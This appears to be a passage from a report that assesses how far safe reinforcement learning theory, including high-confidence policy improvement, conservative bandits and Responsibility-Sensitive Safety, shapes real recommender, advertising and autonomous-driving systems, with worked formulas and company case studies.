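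Theoretical work has continued too. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), describes one method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions, much as the safety layer does. It led to far fewer temperature violations than using penalties in the reward. Another method uses Lyapunov functions, the tool behind the stability proofs of adaptive control, and evaluates temperatures rack by rack instead of treating the whole room as uniform. There appears to be no public record of a data centre that routinely relies on such a proof.

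## Recommender systems and advertising: statistical tests before and during release

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or notifications each user sees, and advertising systems choose how much to bid for the chance to show an advertisement. Companies can usually try a new policy on a small share of users and withdraw it within hours, whereas they can't undo damage to an overheated server. A "safe" policy here usually means one that produces at least as much revenue or engagement as the current policy. Limits on harm to users are rarer, and a guarantee about revenue does not provide them. For example, a policy that keeps people watching videos late into the night would pass a test on watch time.

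### Testing a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under an older one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such estimates into a rule for releasing policies. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is then at most δ. The algorithm works as follows:

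1. Record what the old policy did on each visit, the probability it gave to each action, and the outcome.
2. Use a fifth of the records to pick one promising candidate policy, and keep the rest for a single test.
3. Multiply each outcome in the test records by a weight, the product over all steps of π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). An action that the new policy would take twice as often then counts double.
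4. Average the weighted outcomes and subtract an allowance for chance, which gives a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the required minimum, and otherwise return no policy.

The separate test records matter because a search through thousands of policies will probably find one that merely looks good on the records used for the search.

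The allowance grows quickly as the two policies diverge. A simple version, which *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives, is

allowance = b √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of recorded visits and b is the range of the weighted outcomes. Suppose a shop has 10,000 recorded visits and wants 95 per cent confidence. Its old policy leads to a purchase on 25 per cent of visits. The new policy would always show offer B, and the weighted records suggest a purchase rate of 30 per cent.

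| How often the old policy showed offer B | Largest weight | Allowance | Lower bound on purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of visits | 2 | 2.7 points | 27.3% |
| 25% | 4 | 5.4 points | 24.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 13.6 points | 16.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 136 points | Below zero |

Only in the top row does the new policy pass, although the estimate is 30 per cent in every row.

Long sequences of decisions make this much worse because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Reducing the allowance to 5 percentage points would then take about 770 million visits, compared with about 3,000 for a single decision. *CoinDICE* (2020) identifies this multiplication as the main difficulty for most methods of this kind.

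Thomas and colleagues use a tighter bound that caps very large weighted outcomes. Outcomes in their set-up are never negative, so capping can only lower the average, and the lower bound stays valid. The bound is still very cautious, and made no errors in 100,000 trials of a simulation that allowed a 5 per cent error rate. They also offer two approximate bounds, based on the t-test and on resampling the data, which need fewer records but can exceed the chosen error rate. They call an algorithm that uses these approximate bounds "semi-safe". According to the 2015 paper on doubly robust evaluation, strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use approximate ones.

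The guarantee also covers only one release. If a company repeats the procedure k times, the probability of at least one bad release is at most kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound instead of the 2δ printed in the original paper. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 releases, so there is no longer any guarantee. This is fairly easy to fix by lowering δ. For daily releases over a year with a total error rate of 5 per cent, δ must be about 0.00014, which in the simple formula requires about 2.6 times as many records per test.

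A harder problem is that the proof assumes users will respond in future as they did in the records. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because users' behaviour changes. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) described the assumption as typically false, particularly in digital marketing, its intended application.

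*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies similar bounds to single-step decisions, such as ranking the results of one search. Its algorithm uses these bounds to deploy new models automatically, and the paper includes a proof that the algorithm is safe. With only one step, there are no weights to multiply together, but the estimate is still unreliable when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one favours.

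### A budget for experiments

Conservative bandits deal with the cost of learning on live users. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, considered a company that wants to explore new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times, not just at the end. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the condition as

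r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(a_b)  for every t

where r(a) is the expected reward of action a, a_b is the baseline action, and α is the share of reward the company is willing to risk.

Each use of the baseline increases the loss the learner may risk on later experiments. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per visitor and α is 0.05. An untried option might earn nothing, so the learner must serve 19 visitors with the baseline before trying the option on the twentieth. If later data show that the option earns at least 0.9, the learner can try it once more for each additional visitor it serves with the baseline. Once the data show with enough confidence that the option earns at least 0.95, the learner can use it freely.

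*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a leading algorithm often plays the baseline for a very long time before it starts exploring, and proposes a less cautious test. The theory also requires knowing the baseline's reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which takes a company's existing strategy as the baseline, argues that a good estimate of this reward is often available and extends its algorithm to cases where one is not.

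*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so the learner cannot offset a few very poor choices with better earlier ones. This stricter condition is useful because, under the cumulative condition, a company could meet a 5 per cent limit while giving 5 per cent of its users something worthless. But both conditions measure harm only as lost reward.

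Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms in synthetic environments, and there appears to be no public record of a company running a conservative bandit on live users. Conservative bandits therefore rate "no visible influence".

### From Adobe's research to Facebook's notifications

Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh worked at Adobe, which sells marketing software, and the 2015 paper includes a case study with data from a Fortune 20 company. Adobe therefore had the expertise and an obvious use for the method. But the case study is evidence only that the method can handle realistic data, and no public document shows that Adobe required such a bound before releasing a marketing policy. Adobe's products therefore also rate "no visible influence".

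Facebook did use related research by Thomas. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's platform for training reinforcement-learning policies, which automatically scores each new policy on logged data. One of its scoring methods, MAGIC, comes from a 2016 paper by Thomas and Emma Brunskill.

Facebook used Horizon to train a policy that decided whether to send or drop each push notification. Its reward rose when people interacted with Facebook and fell with each notification sent. The policy sent a notification when the predicted long-term value of sending exceeded that of dropping by more than a threshold. A conventional feedback controller adjusted this threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to that of the previous system, so whatever the policy had learned, it could not easily send people far too many notifications.

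The platform estimates performance but does not require a lower confidence bound. In one example from a real Facebook dataset, the methods predicted that a new policy would earn between 1.5 and 1.8 times as much reward as the old one. Gauci and colleagues do not report whether a live test confirmed this. They use the scores mainly to choose which policies to test live, and a rough ranking may be enough for that.

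Facebook then released the policy to a fraction of its traffic and retrained it daily on the data it generated. The policy at first performed about as well as the old system and soon outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change in training data, since a learner trained only on another policy's records may overestimate the value of actions it has never seen tried. The same problem is a reason to distrust scores calculated before release. This report rates Horizon "idea borrowed" because Facebook screened policies on logged data but did not use the bound that the safety proof relies on.

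### YouTube's capped weights

YouTube uses the same weights to train a policy rather than to approve one. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that nominates videos from a catalogue of millions. It is one of several nominators, and a separate model ranks all their nominations before users see any.

The training data came from earlier recommenders, so an uncorrected learner tends to favour the items they promoted. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy mostly showed the worst ones. The new policy settled on the best item only when it was trained with corrective weights.

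The exact correction would multiply weights over a whole sequence, which makes the result extremely noisy. YouTube made three compromises:

- The training corrects for the choice of the current video, but not for the later choices or for how often the new policy would bring users to the same situation.
- A neural network estimates the old probabilities, because some of the older recommenders were outside the team's control.
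- The software caps each weight at e³, or about 20. If the new policy gives a video a 5 per cent chance and the old one gave it 0.05 per cent, the true weight is 100 but the learner uses 20.

These compromises bias the estimate. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem from research on constrained policy optimisation that bounds the harm from the simplification in the first item, but the bound loosens as the new policy departs further from the old. They also say that methods which guarantee improvement by keeping each update small are not applicable at YouTube, because videos and tastes change so fast that the policy must change substantially. The theorem is therefore least informative for the large updates that YouTube needs, and it does not cover the cap.

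The cap nevertheless improved the product. Raising it to e⁵, or about 148, reduced the bias but also lowered the time users spent watching by 0.52 per cent. The learner probably then relied too heavily on a few recorded choices that happened to do well. Because the company could measure watch time directly, a biased but stable method was the better choice.

The other live tests also showed small gains in viewing. The basic correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 per cent, but did not significantly change watch time. An extended version, which accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. These gains cannot simply be added together because each test compared a new version with the production system of the time.

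YouTube also had to explore, but Chen and colleagues rejected purely random recommendations, which would probably include inappropriate videos. Their policy instead samples from the videos it already rates highly, and this caused no significant loss of watch time. They describe no separate limit on harm to users, and Rawat likewise finds no reported safety, quality or diversity guardrails.

The YouTube policy is rated "idea borrowed" because its designers took the weighting from off-policy research but calculated no bound on a new policy's performance before releasing it. Their method also ignored how often the new policy would bring users to each situation, which introduces bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) avoids this bias by multiplying weights over several steps, but like YouTube's method, it relies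 on estimates of the old policy's probabilities.

### Meta's bidding rule

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider it unsafe to release an under-trained policy even to a small fraction of traffic. They warn that at Meta's scale, even a slightly poor bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

The team solved this by limiting what learning could change. Meta already had a bidding rule that advertisers accepted, with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. The team trained neural networks to find better values for these numbers, then discarded the networks and deployed only the new values. Engineers could inspect and explain the rule as before.

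Collecting the training data still required some experimentation on live traffic. For two weeks, the software randomly varied each bid on a fraction of traffic, typically by about 5 per cent and never by more than 50 per cent. Rawat reports that this reduced performance by about half a per cent during that time, which was close to the most that Meta would accept. The records covered about 200,000 advertising campaigns. Training penalised high estimates of value for bids unlike those in the records, and the team used a simulator to choose which version to test.

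Meta tested the new values in two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions. Its performance metric improved by 0.17 per cent in one test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30) and by 0.16 per cent in the other (0.03 to 0.27). Because both intervals exclude a loss, the live data gave Meta the kind of assurance that high-confidence policy improvement offers before release.

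Korenkevych and colleagues describe a safer way to explore in live auctions, a system by Mou and colleagues that collected data with a "safe exploration policy" combining a learned policy with the existing one. They call the result exciting but think such a system would be hard to run in most production environments, partly because it needs a neural network in live use. Meta's bidding rule rates "no visible influence" because its safety came from keeping a familiar rule, not from a safe-learning theorem or a method built around one.

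### Kuaishou's constrained feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, made more use of the theory. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treats recommendation as a CMDP. The policy should maximise total watch time while keeping the expected numbers of other responses, such as likes, shares and comments, above set minimums.

The team found the standard Lagrangian method unsuitable because finding a good multiplier for each constraint would mean training the policy many times. Also, when a single model predicts the sum of watch time, comments and shares, watch time dominates because the other two are so rare. In a public dataset the team used, users commented on only 0.24 per cent of the videos shown.

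Their method has two stages. It first trains a separate policy for each of the other responses, then trains the main policy to increase watch time without moving too far from those policies. With one such policy, π_int, the ideal main policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π_int(a|s) · exp( A(s, a) / λ )

where A is the extra watch time expected from showing video a, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy shows video X 80 per cent of the time and video Y 20 per cent, and Y's value of A is one unit higher. With λ = 1, the main policy shows Y about 40 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.5, it shows Y about 65 per cent of the time.

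Cai and colleagues prove this formula, but it does not guarantee the original minimums, because staying close to a policy that gets many comments does not ensure any particular number of comments. They also set all the multipliers to the same value for practical reasons, instead of adjusting each one until its constraint held.

The live test compared three learned policies with the platform's default ranking model. The team trained the policies for a couple of days, froze them, and measured their performance within one day.

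| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian-style combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (stage one) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method did better than the combined reward on every measure, which is good evidence for the design. Comments still fell, though by less than the 1 per cent that Cai and colleagues treat as statistically significant for interactions. One possible reason is that the live version merged shares, downloads and comments into a single signal, so more shares could make up for fewer comments. Kuaishou then launched the method fully. The case rates "idea borrowed" because the company stated its goal as a constrained problem but used a method that does not guarantee that the constraints are met.

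Those constraints protect engagement rather than users. The study's closest measure of harm is "hate", a negative response users can give to a video. In tests on recorded data, the two-stage method lowered the hate score by 19 per cent and raised watch time by 2 per cent, compared with a policy that imitated the recorded recommendations. Another algorithm, which did not put watch time first, lowered the hate score by 57 per cent and watch time by 7 per cent. A platform could therefore have accepted less watch time in exchange for a much lower hate score. The published live results do not include hate.

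### Why a small release can replace a proof

In a randomised live test, a company assigns some users to the new policy and others to the old one, then compares the two groups over the same period. This avoids the worst problems of off-policy evaluation, because the company does not have to reweight old records and a change in season or fashion affects both groups alike. The main assumption is that assignment is random, which the company can ensure.

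A small test also limits the loss in advance. If 1 per cent of users get the new policy and it earns nothing from them, the company still keeps about 99 per cent of its expected revenue. A conservative bandit with α = 0.01 gives the same guarantee, but the small test requires no estimates. The limit holds only if the new policy cannot lose more than the old one would have earned from those users, and if the test group does not affect everyone else. Meta's bidding system can fail the first condition by wasting advertisers' money, which helps explain why the team was so careful before its live tests.

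Companies can add guardrail metrics, such as complaints or app crashes, that a new policy must not worsen even if it improves the main metric. If one gets worse, engineers roll back the release, returning users to the old policy. A rollback is similar to a fallback controller, but it acts after the harm has begun. That delay is acceptable when an error causes a few minutes of poor recommendations, but much less so when the harm outlasts the test.

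The statistics behind these tests are much older than research on safe learning, so using them does not raise a system's adoption level. But with these tests, the companies had little need for anything more. A bound calculated from old records has to be pessimistic to be valid, so a company relying on one may reject a good policy that it would have approved after a week's live test.

### Harms that a live test misses

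Some harms take longer to appear than a test lasts. YouTube's policy learned from rewards over a 4-to-10-hour period, and its live tests ran for days. A change that slowly made viewing more compulsive, or left people tired of the service after six months, might look like a success in such a test. Video makers also respond to what a recommender promotes, and their new videos reach users in both the test and control groups, so comparing the groups would miss much of the effect.

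Rare harms are hard to detect too. Suppose a new policy doubles a serious harm that normally affects one user in 100,000. With a million users in each group, there would be about 20 cases under the new policy and 10 under the old one, a difference that could fairly easily arise by chance. Across a billion users, the same change would harm about 10,000 more people.

Small losses can also accumulate, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each reduced comments by 0.6 per cent, as Kuaishou's release may have done, comments would fall by about 6 per cent, although no single test would have found a significant change. A company can guard against this by keeping a small group of users on an old version for many months.

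Tests on small groups can be misleading in auctions, where advertisers' policies compete. Rawat describes a learned bidding policy at Alibaba that raised purchases per unit of spending by 35 per cent when ten advertisers with separate keywords used it, but by 6 per cent when a thousand competing advertisers did. A harmful effect could similarly grow as more advertisers use a policy.

Rolling back a policy does not undo everything it did. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews learning systems that interact with people, including health apps that decide when to send a supportive message. A badly timed series of messages may lead someone to delete the app. The developers can then restore the old policy, but it will not reach that person, and the app will collect no more data from them.

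## Autonomous driving: formal distance rules and safety cases

A fatal crash cannot be undone, so a company needs good evidence of safety before its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to supply part of that evidence by proof. RSS has influenced standards more visibly than it has influenced driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, relies on simulation, crash statistics and a structured argument known as a safety case.

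### A provable following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that is meant to guarantee that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: the car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

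To obey the rule about hitting someone from behind, a car must keep a safe distance. The formula comes from the worst case that RSS considers reasonable:

1. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at a rate of up to a_max. It stops after v_f²/(2a_max).
2. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. In that time it may still be accelerating at a rate a_acc, so it covers v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa_acc.
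3. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_min. It stops after another (v_r + ρa_acc)²/(2a_min).

If the cars start far enough apart, the gap is smallest once both have stopped. The safe distance is therefore the rear car's total minus the front car's:

d = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρa_acc)²/(2a_min) − v_f²/(2a_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Before it brakes, the rear car can cover 15.4 metres and reach 31.5 metres per second. The rest of the safe distance depends on how hard each car brakes.

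| Rear car brakes at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 21 m |
| 6 | 8 | 42 m |
| 4 | 8 | 83 m |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 139 m |

The proof that this distance is enough is by induction, like the one for safety filters. While the gap is safe, the rear car may drive in any way. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has the response time to react, and must then brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not move off until the gap is safe. Because of how d is chosen, no collision can happen during the braking, so each safe period leads to another.

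A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit that results. This keeps the calculation quick in heavy traffic, but it works only because these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

RSS was first stated as equations of motion plus rules in ordinary language, and later researchers made it more rigorous. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates it in a logic of obligations and permissions so that a computer can derive what follows from the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the rule for distances along the lane do not collide, then converts the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. The theorem is therefore very well supported,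 but applying it to a real road is much harder.

### Choosing the numbers

Nobody can measure how hard the unknown car in front can brake, so someone has to choose a value for a_max. If that value is too low, the guarantee fails. In the 21-metre case, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can follow the rule exactly and still hit it at a relative speed of about 11 metres per second.

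Very cautious values also reduce road capacity. At this speed, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 83 metres, compared with about 4,100 with gaps of 21 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values define what road users may reasonably assume about one another. They would allow different values for robots and humans, and for wet or icy roads.

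The distance rule also assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars are known correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They aim for a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving and estimate that this redundancy would let them validate the sensors with about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

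That estimate depends heavily on the subsystems' errors being independent. Suppose each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if 1 per cent of one subsystem's errors coincide with the other's, perhaps because fog affects both, they fail together about once in three million hours. An engineer would have to measure how often the errors coincide, which is much harder than measuring each subsystem's error rate.

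### Mobileye, Baidu and Nvidia

Mobileye presents RSS as part of the driving software in its own products. This is stronger evidence than a plan to use RSS, but it is still the company's own account. There appears to be no public record of how often the rule overrides a Mobileye car's planner, which parameters it uses on the road, or whether the sensors meet the paper's target. Mobileye's products therefore get the rating "method used without its guarantee".

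In 2018, Intel, Mobileye's owner, announced that the Chinese company Baidu would build RSS into Apollo, its self-driving platform. The announcement doesn't show that the formula constrains Baidu's driverless taxis today, so Apollo's rating is "idea borrowed".

Nvidia introduced a similar method, Safety Force Field, in 2019. It assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking along its present path, and calculates the space that user would occupy at each moment during the procedure. The situation is unsafe if two users' regions overlap, so the software must act before that happens. Safety Force Field handles motion along and across the lane in one calculation, whereas RSS has a separate formula for each. Both methods require every road user to keep enough room for an emergency manoeuvre, and both fail if another car brakes harder than the designers assumed. Safety Force Field also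 rates "idea borrowed", because no public evidence shows it controlling cars in routine use.

### A standard made of assumptions

IEEE began developing standard 2846 from RSS, with Intel engineer Jack Weast in charge. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, the aim was a mathematical model of decision-making that anyone could verify.

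The standard published in 2022 is more modest. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account. For instance, a developer must consider how hard the car in front might brake, but may use RSS or another model to decide how the vehicle should respond. IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions, which neither the standard nor the RSS proof specifies.

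The narrower scope probably made the standard easier for Mobileye's competitors to accept. By June 2022, the acting chair was Francesca Favaro of Waymo (IEEE, 2022). IEEE 2846 belongs in the "idea borrowed" category because it keeps the principle of stating reasonable worst cases but not the rule that the proof depends on.

### Simulated drivers in a UN regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver remains ready to take over. Such a system must avoid a collision if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the world forum on vehicle rules, describes two simulated drivers to help authorities decide which collisions such a driver could have avoided.

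One brakes only in an emergency. It needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it starts braking. The other, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates danger, using a distance formula very like that of RSS:

d_safe = uτ + u²/(2b) − w²/(2b_other) + 2 metres

The speeds of the rear and front cars are u and w. The regulation fixes the numbers that Mobileye wanted regulators to fix: a reaction time τ of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking b at 4 metres per second squared, and braking by the other car at 7 metres per second squared. The formula has no term for acceleration during the reaction time. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, it gives a distance of 73 metres.

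The main difference is that the simulated driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks. With both cars at that speed, it starts to brake very gently at a gap of about 75 metres, which includes a further margin of 2 metres. It brakes at 2 m/s² when the gap is 55 metres and at 4 m/s² when it is 35 metres. Under RSS with the 83-metre rule, a car does not have to react at 84 metres, but at 82 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time.

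This difference seems to have been decisive. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), EU researchers tested RSS, the Fuzzy Safety Model and the regulation's two existing models against real traffic data. They found that the fuzzy model best separated preventable from unpreventable collisions, largely because it reflects how careful drivers slow down before an emergency develops. The researchers had designed that model, so an independent comparison would carry more weight, but their explanation is plausible.

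Regulation 157 is rated "idea borrowed" because its drafters' preferred model came out of a direct comparison with RSS. Both models are benchmarks for judging simulated encounters, and the regulation does not require a car to run either one.

The regulation also sets a minimum gap for ordinary driving. At 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, according to the copy in the legal database Lexploria. With the assumptions used earlier, RSS would require 33 metres at that speed if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², or 12 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². A regulator can therefore make RSS stricter or looser than the existing rule by changing only the rear car's assumed braking rate.

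### How many miles are enough?

Mobileye argued for a formal model partly on the grounds that test-driving could never provide enough evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and wanted autonomous cars to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. Testing for that rate would take about a billion hours, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

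Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, had asked a less demanding question. How far must cars drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers? If R is the probability of covering one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the distance is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the same death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because about 96 deaths would have to occur.

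*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because the normal approximation works well with 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before releasing their cars. Since releasing its taxis, Waymo has nearly reached their figure of 275 million miles. The taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million, according to a company blog post (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

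That distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 710 million. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its combined category of crashes causing serious injury or death works out at about three crashes. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough to compare fatality rates in the areas where it operates. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorway driving, lorries and motorcycles.

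Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles to establish how its rates of more common crashes compare with those of human drivers. The table gives both rates per million miles in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, because even the top of Waymo's 95 per cent confidence interval, about nine crashes, is less than a sixth of the human figure.

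The comparison still has weaknesses. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat them without being as safe as an alert driver. Waymo weights the figures towards the districts where its taxis drive most, but cannot adjust them for time of day. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. This correction cannot explain the whole result, because Waymo does not apply it to crashes that deploy airbags, and the reduction in those is equally large. Waymo lists the severity of some of its own crashes as unknown because it could not obtain a police report, so the most serious category may omit a few. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

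Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so the total describes the fleet's past performance better than it describes the latest version. This is a milder form of Mobileye's objection about changes to the code.

These statistics count every crash, whoever was to blame, whereas RSS covers only crashes that the car causes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 96 per cent below the human rate at junctions, but only 48 per cent below it for front-to-rear crashes. The published figures do not separate crashes where the taxi hit the car ahead from those where another driver hit the taxi. A car that followed RSS perfectly could still be hit from behind many times, especially if it braked more sharply than the drivers behind it expected.

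### The argument before release

Waymo uses a safety case to justify a car's first driverless trip, because crash counts only become available later. In a safety case, a developer breaks the possible hazards down by type, sets a standard for each, and presents evidence that the system meets it, all to support the main claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo calls this a "formal" explanation, but it is formal only in being explicit and orderly. An auditor judges whether the evidence is convincing, since a computer can't check it step by step as it can a proof.

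Much of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, a stricter benchmark than the average motorist.

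Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the serious objection that a simulator can accurately predict one driving policy's accident rate and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in ways nobody modelled. Reconstructed crashes are also a selective sample, since they include situations that human drivers failed to handle but none that only software would fail to handle. Waymo's low crash rates since release are good evidence that its simulations and reviews have worked so far, but they cannot rule out a rare fault in a new version.

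Waymo's driving system rates "no visible influence" because its published safety material does not rely on any theorem about driving. Having a Waymo employee chair the IEEE group does not show that the cars use a model like RSS.

### Rule checkers and end-to-end driving

A distance rule fits most easily into software with separate stages for sensing, planning and acting. The sensing stage produces a list of nearby cars with their positions and speeds, and a checker can apply the rule to each car. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands, and may never produce such a list.

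As with other safety filters, the theorem does not depend on how the planner works. In Mobileye's design, reinforcement learning scores possible manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car, and RSS limits what the car may do. Engineers can also put a checker after an end-to-end network, but they have to give the checker its own perception system. The guarantee then depends on that second system, because if it misses a cyclist, the checker will approve a path that hits the cyclist.

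False alarms also matter. If a checker detected a nonexistent obstacle once every 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 17 million miles a month, about Waymo's pace in spring 2026, would brake needlessly 17,000 times a month, and some of those stops would cause rear-end crashes. Designers who remove a detailed perception stage to make driving smoother therefore still need a good one for the checker to be useful.

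Engineers can also run a checker in simulation. The code in *Slow Down, Move Over* includes monitors that measure how closely simulated cars follow the verified model, and engineers could score an end-to-end network's simulated drives in a similar way. This would find faults before release without risking needless braking in traffic, but it would make RSS a test rather than a guarantee.

Regulators have not yet decided how to treat such networks. End-to-end systems are on the agenda of a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

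### The evidence regulators want

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also record safety data in each car and keep reporting on performance after release. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent human. The expected evidence comes from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

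The draft rules centre on a safety case like Waymo's. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that it sets no single performance figure that every car must reach. The meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

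Manufacturers also have to explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver. A proposed revision to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them use different approaches, or combine several, without presuming that any is better. A company could therefore include an RSS proof in its safety case, but would still need evidence about its sensors, its brakes and the behaviour of local drivers. The new rules receive a rating of "no visible influence" because the published accounts of them mention no theorem or formal distance rule.

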